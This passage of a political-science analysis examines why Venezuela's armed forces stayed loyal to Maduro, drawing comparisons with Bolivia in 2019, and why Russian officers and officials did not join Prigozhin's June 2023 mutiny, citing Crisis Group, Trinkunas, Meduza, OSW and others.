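Senior officers also benefited from Maduro's government, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. Maduro came to office in 2013 without Chávez's military background or oil revenue, and he gave the armed forces more power in return for displays of loyalty. According to Crisis Group, Venezuela had over 2,000 active and retired generals and admirals, against well under a thousand in the much larger American forces. The Venezuelan academic quoted earlier put the number above 3,000. The president controls promotions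 from colonel upwards, and each new general needs a post.

Many of these posts were in business. Between 2013 and 2017 the government set up about fourteen military companies, in fields from banking to mining. By 2017 officers headed at least 60 of the 576 state companies, according to the Venezuelan branch of Transparency International, and a National Guard general ran the state oil company PDVSA. From 2016 the Defence Ministry oversaw the production and distribution of food and medicine, including subsidised parcels for six million families. Journalists found systematic corruption in the parcel programme. In the south, the government put the armed forces in charge of security around a new mining zone and let a military company extract the minerals.

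In mid-2019 a general's official pay was worth no more than about $10 a month at the exchange rate, and a low-ranking soldier's slightly over $2. A general's standard of living therefore depended on what he could make from his post, legally or otherwise. Some senior officers enriched themselves through drug trafficking and smuggling, according to Trinkunas (2021) in *Venezuela's Bolivarian Armed Force*. One officer who had recently resigned told Crisis Group that middle-ranking officers "fight tooth and nail" for administrative jobs with access to resources, and were far less interested in commanding troops. This also helped Maduro, because officers in administrative jobs, such as running a food warehouse, had no troops to lead in a coup.

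Profit works differently from fear in the payoff model. Suppose that a general's business is worth 30 to him and that any new government would take it away, whichever side he had been on. His threshold for joining rises only from 0.77 to 0.81, because he loses the business if Maduro falls, whether or not he joins. In the original example, each general gained 10 if they all defected together, and only their uncertainty about each other stopped them. Now each would gain 10 but lose a business worth 30, so they would not want to defect even if they could coordinate. A broadcast or show of momentum would not change that, although a general who became convinced that Maduro was finished would still have reason to save what he could.

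Guilt has the same effect if officers who change sides can still be prosecuted. An officer who expects a trial after any change of government is worse off under the challenger, so he hopes that the incumbent survives. Trinkunas argues that this fear extended well beyond the worst offenders. Corruption touched even officers who had committed no serious crime, and those who had only ignored it could expect a new government to blame them along with their colleagues. He reports that senior officers knew what had happened to the armed forces of Argentina and Peru after their transitions, including prosecutions and deep budget cuts. A credible amnesty would have weakened officers' ties to the incumbent by giving defectors protection that loyalists did not have, but the amnesty bill of January 2019 was vaguely worded and did not have this effect.

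### Why the ranks deserted

Lower-ranking soldiers had no stake in an oil company to protect. A military doctor told Berwick that many enlisted men were underweight and lived mainly on pasta and lentils. According to leaked figures cited by Trinkunas, over 10,000 members had deserted from the National Guard alone since 2015, out of a nominal strength of about 80,000. That is many times the roughly 1,400 soldiers and police who crossed the border in early 2019.

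For a miserable soldier who cannot trust his colleagues, deserting is easier than rebelling. He can walk to Colombia alone without telling anyone beforehand, but he needs others to join him in a rebellion. Desertion also removes soldiers who might have joined a rebellion, so desertion on this scale may have weakened the army and made Maduro safer from it.

Some sergeants did rebel. At four in the morning on 21 January 2019, two days before Guaidó declared himself president, at least 24 members of the National Guard released a video from their base at Cotiza, in Caracas, rejecting Maduro and asking people to take to the streets. Residents came out in support. Units from the DGCIM, SEBIN, two police forces and the National Guard itself soon confronted the sergeants and opened fire, but the sergeants took cover and tried to negotiate their surrender. Nobody died, and the authorities arrested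 the group. Soldiers in other barracks could see that help might not come if they rebelled. The UN Human Rights Council's mission found reasonable grounds to believe that people the DGCIM detained over the rising suffered the same kinds of abuse as other military prisoners.

### Fear, interest and principle

In a paper subtitled "Fear and Interest in the Face of Political Change", Trinkunas argues that the army stayed loyal out of fear and self-interest. Officers feared that the institution would lose its power and budget, and that they themselves would be prosecuted. Promotion and profitable postings depended on loyalty, and the DGCIM watched for signs of disloyalty. He thinks perhaps only a minority were ideologically committed. Officers repeated the official doctrine because that was safest, and he expects that most would have accepted another leader from Chávez's movement who managed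 the economy better and promised them immunity.

Crisis Group describes the same businesses and "draconian" controls, but gives more weight to what officers believed. For many, it writes, political attitudes were "rooted in principle and tradition, rather than fears and material prospects". Nearly two decades of teaching had tied the army's identity to Chávez's revolution. Officers who disliked Maduro's economic record could still dislike the idea of a coup more, partly because all six attempts since the last military dictatorship ended in 1958 had failed. Junior officers told Crisis Group that Padrino López was loyal to Maduro but also respected the constitution. In 2015 he had reportedly insisted that the government accept its defeat in the legislative elections.

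Both accounts rely on testimony that is hard to verify. In an army where agents record disloyal remarks, an officer who talks about principle may be sincere or may be careful. Crisis Group interviewed officers in Caracas, who risked more by speaking candidly than the exile and the academics whom Trinkunas consulted, but the exile had reasons to describe former colleagues as frightened or bought. Officers' reaction to the amnesty, which by both accounts offended them, is better evidence. Trinkunas reports that many junior officers felt they had done nothing wrong and resented an offer that treated them as guilty unless they backed Guaidó. An officer who acted only from fear and self-interest would have ignored a pardon he did not need, so the fact that some felt insulted supports Crisis Group's view of the middle and lower ranks. It is weaker evidence about the generals, who had much more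 to fear and made much larger profits.

The disagreement leads to different advice. In September 2019, Crisis Group told the opposition to stop trying to split the armed forces and to bring them into negotiations as an institution, with guarantees for their autonomy and careers. Trinkunas wanted the opposition to distance itself from the United States, set out a future for the armed forces that officers could accept, and separate the worst offenders from everybody else. Separating the worst offenders is the more promising way to weaken shared guilt, because an officer with a clean record would learn that he need not share the torturers' punishment.

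### Divided forces in other countries

According to Trinkunas, Maduro could call on not only the regular army but also the militia, SEBIN, the national police and its special forces, and armed groups outside the state, including some that he had allowed to control territory. A dissident officer had to expect to fight at least some of these forces. In 2018 the government claimed that the militia had 1.6 million members, though one military analyst doubted that more than a tenth had serious training.

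Coup-proofing of this kind is common. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether it works, using data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Coups were less likely to succeed where rulers balanced the regular army with presidential guards, militarised police or militias. But she did not find that such forces deterred officers from trying, and setting up a new one could provoke an attempt because regular officers resented it. Cotiza fits this pattern, because other services quickly stopped the attempt. The link between new forces and coup attempts should be treated with some caution, since rulers build these forces when they already fear a coup, and this alone would produce such a link.

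A security force set up to counterbalance the army protects a ruler only while it is loyal. The intelligence service, SEBIN, was one of Maduro's counterweights to the army, and its director was the only senior official to break with him on 30 April 2019.

Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) compares rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran, and distinguishes two ways a ruler can keep soldiers loyal: rewarding and punishing individuals, or favouring an ethnic or religious group and filling the army with its members. Individual rewards work in quiet times but can fail quickly in a serious rebellion, as they did in Iran in 1979, because soldiers who stay for the benefits leave once they doubt that the ruler will remain in power to provide them. Favouring a group keeps its members loyal even then, because they expect to suffer together under the rebels,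 but it gives soldiers outside the group more reason to leave. Three cases are too few to show how general this pattern is. Maduro rewarded individuals, including through the generals' businesses, rather than relying on ethnicity. This should have made his army more likely to break apart in a crisis, but shared guilt may have helped hold it together, as group membership did in Syria.

Holger Albrecht and Dorothy Ohl, in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016), objected to treating an army as a single actor that either defects or does not. Drawing on the Arab uprisings of 2011, they distinguished soldiers who leave from those who turn on the regime, and commanders from ordinary soldiers. These distinctions matter in Venezuela, where few generals defected in 2019 but many guardsmen went missing, so the army could look solid or falling apart depending on which group was counted.

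### Bolivia, November 2019

Six months after Guaidó's uprising, General Williams Kaliman, the commander of Bolivia's armed forces, publicly suggested that President Evo Morales resign, a step no serving Venezuelan commander had taken against Maduro. Morales had claimed victory in an election on 20 October 2019, and opponents who accused him of fraud protested for three weeks. On 8 November police in Cochabamba mutinied, and the mutiny spread to other cities. The next day the armed forces announced that they would not confront the people. On the morning of 10 November, election auditors from the Organization of American States reported serious irregularities, and Morales agreed to hold a new vote. Kaliman made his suggestion that afternoon, and Morales resigned within hours and left for Mexico.

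Kaliman had been regarded as loyal to Morales, so it is hard to argue that he had always been a different sort of man from Padrino López, but he was in a different position. The Bolivian police had already revolted, so he was not the first to act and could see which way events were going. He also could not easily stay out of the conflict. In Caracas the army mostly stayed in barracks while the National Guard, the police and the colectivos dealt with the crowds. Without the police, Morales could have kept order only by sending soldiers against protesters and perhaps against policemen. Inaction by the army helped Maduro, but it would have brought Morales down almost as surely as acting against him.

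Kaliman also had less to fear than Venezuelan officers. Bolivia had no military counter-intelligence service with a record like the DGCIM's, and officers could talk to each other with less risk of torture. Morales had courted the armed forces with money and posts, but they controlled far less of the economy than Venezuela's did. Kaliman's act was also smaller, because he urged a president to resign but did not have to recognise a rival endorsed by a foreign power. Reward does little to explain what he did, since the new president, Jeanine Áñez, replaced him within days, and Bolivian prosecutors later sought his arrest.

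The contrast with Bolivia is consistent with the account of fear and profit, but it doesn't show that they made the difference. Bolivia also had a fresh election dispute, an auditors' report, a police mutiny and a president who had himself retreated that morning, and any of these could have been enough to explain the outcome. A supporter of Singh would point to the mutiny, which made Morales look beaten before the army said anything. Crisis Group's emphasis on principle also fits, because many officers object on principle to firing on civilians. With so many differences, this one case shows only that a commander who has long seemed loyal can quickly abandon a president once circumstances change.

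April 2002 is a closer comparison because Venezuelan officers did change sides then, before the Cuban agreements and most of the military businesses. After a march in Caracas ended in deaths, senior commanders publicly turned against Chávez and detained him, and other officers helped to restore him two days later. Chávez then purged the armed forces, and for the next seventeen years he and Maduro chose whom to promote. The generals of 2019 may have stayed loyal because the DGCIM frightened them and the state companies paid them, or because the men most likely to rebel had left long before.

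## Whose support Prigozhin sought and what he offered

Unlike Guaidó, Prigozhin never published terms on which officers could join him. The best clues to whose support he expected are his quarrel with the Defence Ministry, the generals he praised and the demands he made during the march. These suggest that he wanted Putin's support most of all, and hoped that sympathetic officers would stand aside while he sought it.

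### The order to sign contracts

The ministry's order on contracts, issued on 10 June 2023, applied to every volunteer formation. Prigozhin refused the next day, saying that Wagner acted in Putin's interests but did not take orders from Shoigu. On 13 June Putin publicly backed the ministry, according to *Prigozhin’s Mutiny by the Hour* (Pir-Budagyan, 2023), a timeline of that month's events.

Prigozhin had a profitable position to protect. Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles for wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023, and that Prigozhin's company Concord had received another 80 billion for feeding the army. Putin was trying to discredit him by then, so the figures need some caution. In his message of 26 June, which Meduza summarised, Prigozhin said his fighters objected too, and that almost none of them would sign because they knew it would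 ruin Wagner as a fighting force.

Prigozhin first looked for a way around the order. He drafted his own contract and waited for the ministry to answer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Defiant Prigozhin refuses to lay down arms* (2023). He also asked to put Wagner under the National Guard or to take charge of territorial defence in the border regions, but neither request succeeded, a source told Meduza (*They thought the risk was nil*, 2023). He seems to have been willing to accept a superior other than Shoigu. Kremlin officials discussed him in meetings and decided there was no risk of an armed revolt, because they thought only a madman would attempt one.

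On 21 June, two days before the missile strike that Prigozhin later gave as his reason for acting, American intelligence officials told their government that he was preparing to move against the military leadership. Western officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had originally planned to seize Shoigu and Gerasimov while the two visited a region bordering Ukraine. They said he started early because the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had discovered the plan two days before he meant to carry it out. None of this is proven, but seizing the two men would have been a better plan than the march. Prigozhin could then have told officers that the quarrel was already over, which is the kind of claim that Singh thinks wins coups, rather than asking them, as he did, to believe that he would win.

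### From Friday evening to Saturday night

At 9.25 p.m. Moscow time on Friday 23 June, Prigozhin announced that Wagner's commanders had decided to punish those responsible for Russian deaths, and that his men would destroy anyone who resisted, including soldiers. The ministry denied the strike at 9.48. A minute later Prigozhin said he had 25,000 men and called on others to join them. By 10.39 he had denied that this was a coup, called it a "march for justice" and claimed that most of the military supported him.

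That night, someone from the presidential administration telephoned Prigozhin and suggested that he back down and blame his recordings on hackers and faked voices, according to a Russian report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Putin tried to negotiate with Prigozhin, unsuccessfully* (2023). He refused, and the FSB opened a criminal case against him. The account comes from unnamed officials, but it fits with their belief at the time that he was bluffing to win a concession.

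At about 2 a.m. he said that his forces had entered Russia and would go "until the end". Soon after 5 a.m., fighters with silver armbands surrounded the headquarters in Rostov, from which the army ran much of its war in Ukraine. At 7.42 he released a video saying he controlled the city's military facilities. He held the headquarters but had not caught Shoigu or Gerasimov, the two men he had come for, who he said had fled Rostov.

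That morning the Defence Ministry told Wagner's fighters that Prigozhin had tricked them, that "many of your comrades" had already realised their mistake, and that it guaranteed the safety of anyone who got in touch, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Wagner withdraws from Moscow, Prigozhin leaves for Belarus after striking deal* (2023). The clearest public promise of safety for changing sides that day therefore came from the government. Both sides also claimed, without offering proof, that the other's men were already deserting.

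Meanwhile, a Wagner column drove north. In the morning, Reuters and the BBC quoted sources saying that Wagner held the military facilities in Voronezh, about halfway to Moscow. By 2.36 p.m., a Russian news outlet had reported Wagner vehicles at Yelets and Yefremov, about 360 kilometres from Moscow by road, according to Pir-Budagyan.

How much closer they came to Moscow is uncertain. Prigozhin said he got within 200 kilometres, according to Euronews' *Wagner leader Prigozhin breaks his silence issuing first audio statement since mutiny* (2023). Pir-Budagyan writes in the introduction that some of Prigozhin's men reached Kolomna, about 120 kilometres away, but the entry for that afternoon attributes this to "rumors" on a pro-war Telegram channel. Another pro-war channel reported scouts at Kashira, in the Moscow region. Photographs and videos confirm Wagner's presence only as far as the north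 of Lipetsk region, about 330 kilometres from Moscow.

Meduza reports that Prigozhin announced just after 8.30 p.m. that his men were turning back, while Pir-Budagyan puts the announcement about an hour earlier. Lukashenko's press service said that Prigozhin had accepted his offer to stop, and that a solution with safety guarantees for Wagner's fighters had been proposed. The Kremlin said that Prigozhin would move to Belarus and that the state would drop the case against him. Neither the press service nor the Kremlin promised him that Shoigu or Gerasimov would be removed.

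### How many marched and how many died

Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, the highest estimate of his force. He had a reason to exaggerate, because officers would have been readier to join a large force than a small one. British intelligence reportedly counted about 8,000 men in the whole mutiny. Russian military bloggers estimated that 4,000 were in the column heading for Moscow, and a source close to the Russian-installed leadership in Donetsk estimated 5,000. These estimates are compatible with the British figure, since the remaining men could have stayed in Rostov and elsewhere. The political scientist Burilkov, in *The downfall of Prigozhin*, also thought that only a minority of Wagner's roughly 20,000 fighters had followed Prigozhin.

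Wagner's leadership also tried to call up more of its own men. Two fighters on leave near Moscow told Novaya Gazeta Europe that the leadership had ordered them to be ready to move towards the approaching units. A military expert told the same outlet that Wagner might have at least 30,000 former fighters to draw on. This was one of the few times anyone outside the marching force received a definite instruction, and it went to people who already belonged to Wagner.

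Prigozhin claimed that 60 to 70 men had joined him on the way and that half the army was ready to join. Even if the first number was right, those men would have added less than 0.3 per cent to the force he claimed to have. Meduza's *Putin was nowhere to be found* (2023) reports that no soldiers joined him in the first hours, and Burilkov reports that no army or security unit defected as a whole.

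Most of the dead on the government side were aircrew. On Saturday morning Fighterbomber, a Telegram channel run by a former air force officer, reported that Wagner had shot down three helicopters and that their crews had survived. By evening, pro-war channels listed six helicopters and one plane, an airborne command post, as lost. Meduza reported that thirteen pilots had died. The defence publisher Janes thought as many as 29 people could have died, based on the crews needed to fly all the aircraft reportedly lost, though some crew members may have survived. Prigozhin claimed that he had not killed a single soldier "on the ground", which leaves out the aircrews.

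Reports also disagree about the missile strike that he said had provoked him. In their accounts of his message of 26 June, Euronews mentions 30 fighters, while Daily Sabah's *Wagner didn't seek to overthrow Russian govt* gives about 1,000 dead. No evidence has appeared for either number, and journalists who examined a video of the supposed aftermath thought it looked staged.

### The officers who had lost favour

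Outside Wagner, Prigozhin may have hoped for help from a particular generation of officers. The political scientist Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, traced this group to the reforms of 2008 to 2012 under Defence Minister Anatoly Serdyukov and his chief of general staff, Nikolai Makarov. Serdyukov and Makarov discharged 80 per cent of the army's colonels and 70 per cent of its majors, and younger officers rose quickly to replace them. After Shoigu and Gerasimov took over, many of these younger officers' careers stalled. They did not owe their rise to the new leadership and could believe that the army would have fought better in Ukraine if the reforms had continued. Komin argued that Prigozhin expected them to stay neutral or give him silent support.

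Two generals illustrate the argument. Long before the mutiny, Prigozhin had said openly that he wanted Mikhail Mizintsev in Shoigu's job and Surovikin in Gerasimov's. Mizintsev had run a new command centre in the General Staff under the reformers. He later directed the siege of Mariupol, lost his position in the army and became a deputy commander of Wagner. Surovikin had headed the new military police. He took command of the war in Ukraine in October 2022, but Gerasimov replaced him in January 2023.

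Komin also suggested that Prigozhin hoped for support from within the political elite if the march went well. Komin gave the example of Alexei Dyumin, the governor of Tula region, a former bodyguard of Putin and former deputy defence minister who had reportedly got on badly with Shoigu. Dyumin did not join the many governors who condemned the mutiny on 24 June. Some reports that evening credited him with negotiating the halt to the march, but his press service denied it.

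### Sympathy and inaction

There is some direct evidence that senior officials sympathized with Prigozhin. The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, found that Surovikin had a personal registration with Wagner, and CNN reported that at least 30 other senior military and intelligence officials had one too. American officials said there were signs that other generals might have supported Prigozhin's attempt to change the ministry's leadership by force. The Warsaw think tank OSW wrote in *Prigozhin’s mutiny as a stress test for the Putin system* that some generals shared his views and may even have encouraged him, but it did not name them.

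However, Surovikin and Mizintsev, the two men Prigozhin wanted to promote, did not help him in public, although they had more to gain than almost anyone. A person who had known Prigozhin since the 1990s told the *Financial Times* that they had been "running around like idiots" trying to talk him out of the mutiny. If this is true, even a long-standing grievance and the prospect of one of the army's top jobs did not win them over. Surovikin, the best-known general on Komin's list, also commanded the Aerospace Forces, which fought Wagner harder than any other service and lost crews attacking its column. He may not have given the order to attack, and Prigozhin blamed Gerasimov for it.

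Komin relied more on officers' inaction, which he compared to a "go slow" strike. He also suggested that Mizintsev's reputation might have helped Wagner take the Rostov headquarters without bloodshed. But officers who had no orders and faced tanks could have been just as passive without sympathising with Prigozhin. OSW pointed to unclear orders, a shortage of men and equipment, and possible reluctance to obey. It added that Prigozhin had attacked the ministry for months without punishment, so the security services thought he had the Kremlin's support. A garrison commander who believed this might have let the column pass because he thought he was obeying Putin.

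Komin did not compare the careers of commanders who stood aside with those of commanders who resisted, which a proper test of his argument would require. The generation he described may also be too broad to predict much. After such a large clear-out, most senior officers of 2023 had probably risen during the reforms or later, and Shoigu had by then approved promotions for more than ten years. Shoigu had also confirmed Mizintsev and Surovikin in their new posts. Komin's account of whom Prigozhin had in mind is plausible, but there is little evidence that they acted for him.

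### Why nobody prominent joined him

Prigozhin's demands would have done little for anyone who helped him, and an army officer had no obvious reason to risk prison so that Wagner, a private company, could keep its privileges. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that Prigozhin wanted Shoigu's removal, control over Wagner's affairs and more money, and called the demands "vague and strange". Burilkov thought Wagner's special status mattered more to Prigozhin than his feud with Shoigu and Gerasimov.

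Many officers may have wanted a new minister, but if Prigozhin had won, they would have got one whether or not they helped. In the payoff model, this makes the reward for waiting, r, as large as the reward for joining early, R. The threshold C/(C+R−r) then becomes C/C, or 100 per cent, so an officer would join early only if he were certain that Prigozhin would win. To lower the threshold, Prigozhin had to offer something extra to those who joined early.

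He also frightened people who might have agreed with him. In early June he called for senior defence officials to face the death penalty, and his press service published a video of a captured lieutenant colonel confessing that he had ordered his men to fire on Wagner. An officer who shared Prigozhin's anger about ammunition could still have feared the same treatment.

Civilian officials had even less reason to trust him. Burilkov described him as an outsider who, unlike most powerful Russians, had not come up through elite Soviet institutions. OSW wrote that regional governors distrusted him because of his attacks on the elite, conflicts of interest and personal feuds, with the governors of St Petersburg, Belgorod and Sverdlovsk among his strongest opponents. Businessmen also worried about their property, which in practice only the president guaranteed. OSW judged that the elite were not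 very determined to defend the existing order, under which most of them were losing money. But even those who disliked Putin's war could fear for their assets if he lost control.

Prigozhin also did not say who would govern if he won, so a minister thinking of joining him had no future government to negotiate with. He had candidates for two military posts, but on 9 June he had denied having any political ambitions, and he still recognised Putin as president. If Putin gave way, he would remain in office and would know who had sided with an armed mutiny against the defence ministry. If Putin fell, nobody knew who would replace him.

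Putin made joining the mutiny far more dangerous with a speech at 10 a.m. on 24 June. In the speech, which Meduza translated in full, he called the mutiny a "stab in the back" and compared it to 1917, when by his account intrigue behind the army's back had cost Russia victory in the First World War and led to civil war. He said the armed forces had received their orders. He did not name Prigozhin. He took the ministry's side but did not defend its record or mention Shoigu or Gerasimov. He also praised the Wagner fighters who had died in Ukraine. That praise and his appeal to stop gave ordinary fighters, but not their leaders, a way to back out.

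Komin thought that by backing the armed forces so firmly, Putin had prevented other parts of the state from showing solidarity with Wagner. Earlier that morning the Kremlin had been more cautious, advising governors not to "get personal about Prigozhin". The address also ruined Prigozhin's plan, because only Putin could have granted the dismissals he wanted. Once Putin had called the march treason, Prigozhin could hardly win without defeating him, which he said he had never intended to do.

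Putin's address helps explain why support for Prigozhin became so unlikely on Saturday, but it does not fully explain why there was none on Friday night. At 9.49 that evening Prigozhin called for others to join him, and no prominent general or official did so in the twelve hours before Putin spoke. Much of that time was the middle of the night, and many people were probably waiting to hear from the president, but they already knew that he had backed the ministry over the contracts.

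### Why Prigozhin stopped

Prigozhin said he had stopped to avoid shedding Russian blood. Meduza objected that he had plainly been willing to shed some, since pilots had already died. In his message of 26 June, according to Daily Sabah, he said he stopped when he realised that he would have to confront the troops waiting ahead. This explanation is more believable, because a willingness to shoot down helicopters from a moving column does not imply a willingness to fight through a defended river crossing.

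Other accounts of that afternoon support this explanation. Prigozhin's column was approaching the Oka River, where the army and the National Guard had set up their first line of defence. Meduza's sources said that he tried to telephone Putin around midday, that Putin refused to speak to him, and that he had probably realised he had "gone too far". Re: Russia saw the march as armed bargaining and argued that it lost its purpose once Putin would not negotiate and the next step was to attack regular troops. The Institute for the Study of War thought that Wagner could probably have reached the outskirts of Moscow. But that would not have given Prigozhin control of the city, and he had no sign that its garrison would join him.

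Lukashenko claimed a larger role. He said that Putin had already decided to "whack" Wagner when he telephoned, and that he persuaded Putin to wait. By his account, he then told Prigozhin that nobody would hand over Shoigu or Gerasimov and that Putin would not meet him, and Prigozhin gave up both demands over several calls. The published terms fit this account, but Lukashenko was describing his own success. One of Meduza's sources said that Prigozhin needed a trusted third party to save face, and that senior Russian officials, including Putin's chief of staff and the secretary of the Security Council, also took part in the talks.

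Putin claimed on 26 June that he had ordered steps to avoid large-scale bloodshed, according to DW's *Vladimir Putin*. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023), the analyst David Sharp also thought the authorities had chosen not to back Prigozhin into a corner. Restraint may well have been their policy by the evening, but it is less clear that they had planned it from the start. Ukrainian officials said Putin issued no orders for most of the day, and the director of the CIA said Russian decision-makers had "appeared to be adrift".

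Several other explanations for the halt remain unproven. Unnamed British security sources said that Russian intelligence had threatened the families of Wagner's leaders during the march. This would help explain a sudden retreat, but nobody has produced evidence that the threats reached Prigozhin or changed his mind. A pro-war Telegram channel guessed that Prigozhin had secured the removal of Shoigu and Gerasimov. Lukashenko's account contradicts this, and Shoigu stayed in office for almost another year. The plan to capture both men, if it existed, would explain why Prigozhin seemed to be improvising, but not why he gave up when he did. Putin's refusal to talk, the defended river and the lack of army support are enough to explain the halt.

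Prigozhin eventually got his meeting when Putin received him and Wagner's commanders at the Kremlin on 29 June, where they told the president they were his staunch supporters, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin confirms Prigozhin met with Putin after Wagner mutiny* (2023). The guarantees Lukashenko announced on 24 June were for Wagner's fighters, and he did not mention soldiers or police who might have joined them. An officer who had joined Prigozhin that morning would have learned by nightfall that Prigozhin had made a deal whose announced terms did not cover officers like him.

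## What Russian officials did during the march

Prigozhin called on others to join him at 9.49 p.m. on Friday 23 June 2023 and turned his column back about 22 hours later. In between, a few generals appealed to his men to stop, most regional governors declared their support for Putin after the Kremlin telephoned them, and some officials and businessmen left Moscow. Many others said and did nothing in public.

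### The first night

At least two senior officers publicly opposed the march before Putin did. At 2.13 a.m. on Saturday the Defence Ministry released a video in which Surovikin asked Wagner's fighters to stop, obey the president and settle their disputes peacefully, according to Pir-Budagyan. Alekseyev's video from the same night was harsher and called their actions "a stab in the back", the phrase Putin used in his address almost eight hours later. But Surovikin may not have spoken freely, because the ministry that Prigozhin was attacking published his appeal, and refusing to record it would have been dangerous for a general with ties to Wagner.

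Their superiors were less visible. Goode notes in *Spinning Prigozhin*, a study of state television's coverage, that neither Shoigu nor Gerasimov responded to Prigozhin's personal attacks. Shoigu did not appear in public until Monday morning, when the ministry released footage of him in a helicopter and at a command post without saying when or where it was filmed.

Civilian officials knew little. The journalists Farida Rustamova and Maxim Tovkaylo exchanged messages with contacts in the Kremlin, the government and state companies, and described the replies in The Moscow Times' *‘We Were Called In for a Meeting and Handed Weapons’*. On Friday evening they asked people whether they understood what was going on. The typical answer was "I have no idea", and some people did not reply. On Saturday a federal official told them, "We don't receive any internal information." All these sources are anonymous,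 and officials who did nothing had a reason to claim ignorance. However, the journalists collected some of the replies during the crisis, before officials knew whether they would have to justify their inaction.

### The governors

Around 10 a.m., after Putin's address, the presidential administration began telephoning governors, deputies and senators to demand that they publicly declare their support for him. Pareek (2023), for Janes, thought that Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy head, had probably coordinated the governors' statements. According to OSW, almost all the regional heads complied, and many used similar words. OSW suggested that they had said so little earlier because they were confused, or because Moscow had told them to wait for the president. Some statements were vague and late, and OSW did not rule out that the delay was deliberate.

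Some leaders did not need a call from the Kremlin to speak out. An official in one region told Rustamova and Tovkaylo that he and his colleagues had already recorded a video before the Kremlin called. Petrenko (2023) reported in *Wagner PMC mutiny* that the Moscow-installed heads of occupied Donetsk, Luhansk and Zaporizhzhia had declared their support for Putin by 11.58 a.m. Yevgeny Kuyvashev, the governor of Sverdlovsk, reminded people that he had called Prigozhin a major problem many months before. He had a personal reason to speak, because Prigozhin had threatened him with execution in a quarrel over burying Wagner's dead, according to NeMoskva (2023).

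The governors of Rostov and Lipetsk urged residents to stay indoors and support the authorities. Wagner's men were in both regions, so they took a greater risk than a governor in Siberia who issued much the same statement.

The leaders of several ethnic republics were more guarded. The Moscow Times' *Wagner Mutiny Stirs Panic, Uncertainty and Hope for Change* reports that Tatarstan went ahead with its summer festival that day. Tatarstan's head, Rustam Minnikhanov, issued a brief statement that appeared in pro-government media but never on his own website or social media pages. In Sakha, in the Far East, state-linked media did not mention the mutiny until it was over, while more than 230,000 people attended the regional new year celebrations. Alexei Tsydenov, the head of Buryatia, told Wagner's fighters in a video, "We are watching all your ups and downs equally."

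A Buryat analyst called Tsydenov's message the most favourable to Wagner from any regional leader. But Buryatia had one of the highest casualty counts in the war, so he also had reason to speak gently to soldiers and their families. Much of the article's interpretation comes from activists and critics of these leaders, who were likely to see hesitation as disloyalty. Leaders in the North Caucasus were less guarded. Chambers found in *Prigozhin's Rebellion and the North Caucasus* that the head of every republic there had issued at least a basic statement of support for Putin that day.

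Governor Alexei Dyumin of Tula was the most conspicuous exception. His region lay on Wagner's route, but he made no statement for either side and did not declare a state of emergency, according to Janes (2023). State television listed Tula among the regions that had cancelled public events, so his administration took at least some action.

### Kadyrov and the Chechen units

Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, had spent months criticising the military leadership alongside Prigozhin. According to the Moscow Times article on the republics, he took some 16 hours to respond to the mutiny. But according to Pir-Budagyan's log, he condemned it at 11.48 a.m. on Saturday, a little over 14 hours after Prigozhin's announcement at 9.25 p.m. and less than two hours after Putin's address. Kadyrov may have been waiting to see who would win, or for Putin to speak. Abubakar Yangulbayev, a Chechen human rights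 lawyer and critic of Kadyrov, thought that he had probably been asleep or unwell.

When Kadyrov did speak, he called the mutiny a betrayal and announced that his units were on their way. OSW read this as an attempt to atone for his earlier ties with Prigozhin, and interpreted the response of Roman Starovoit, the governor of Kursk, the same way. If so, forceful condemnation is as hard to interpret as silence, because officials under suspicion had more need to prove their loyalty.

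According to Aleksandrov's *Akhmat to the rescue*, Kadyrov's Akhmat force was the only military unit in Russia that publicly declared itself ready to put down the mutiny. A Telegram channel reported Akhmat fighters on the road to Rostov at 4.23 p.m., but Chechen units entered the city only after Wagner had left. Their commander claimed that they had come within a few hundred metres of Wagner's fighters, though Chambers found no eyewitness who confirmed it. Other Chechen units patrolled Kolomna, south-east of Moscow and far from the column. Elena Milashina, a Russian journalist who covers Chechnya, was certain that the Chechen units would have fought if ordered to, but Prigozhin turned back before this could be tested.

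### Leaving Moscow, or staying at the dacha

From Friday evening, some civilian officials, managers of state companies and their relatives looked for tickets out of Moscow. By Saturday, fares to nearby countries such as Turkey had risen as much as fivefold, and that day's flights were almost sold out. The investigative outlet Vazhniye Istorii used flight-tracking data to show that private jets belonging to the industry minister, Denis Manturov, and the businessmen Arkady Rotenberg and Vladimir Potanin left Russia on 24 June.

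Tracking data identify aircraft but not their passengers. An acquaintance of Manturov confirmed that the minister had flown to Turkey but said he had planned the weekend long before. Some of the other travellers had probably planned their trips too, since it was a Saturday in June. But Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house of parliament, in effect confirmed three days later that frightened officials had been leaving the country. Sergei Mironov, who leads a party loyal to the Kremlin, demanded an investigation into the queue of officials at one airport's private terminal.

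A businessman could leave and wait out the crisis in safety, even if he hoped, for the sake of his property, that Putin would win.

The people who stayed behaved in very different ways. One employee of the presidential administration spent the day landscaping his garden. Anton Siluanov, the finance minister, ordered his staff back from holidays and business trips, but they only had to return by Monday. A state company in central Moscow armed employees who had military experience and sent them to patrol the street. Their boss told them they would "eliminate the terrorists until the last bullet".

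Economic officials later described their conduct as loyal. "We did not betray the president," a senior central bank official says in *Fighting spirit*, a report by the European foreign policy think tank ECFR. He argued that nobody in the government's economic team had sympathised with Prigozhin, unlike members of the military and security elites. He may well have been right, but Prigozhin had not asked the central bank for anything, so its officials' loyalty was not tested.

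### Timing the declarations

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of when each official declared loyalty. The closest is Goode's record of which political figures appeared in support of Putin in the bulletins of First Channel, one of the main state broadcasters. During the morning and afternoon of 24 June, only the speakers of the two chambers of parliament and Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, appeared. By 6 p.m. the channel had added two senior members of Putin's party, Starovoit, Kadyrov and the heads of occupied Donetsk and Luhansk. The leaders of two tolerated opposition parties, including Mironov, appeared only at 9 p.m., when the crisis was nearly over.

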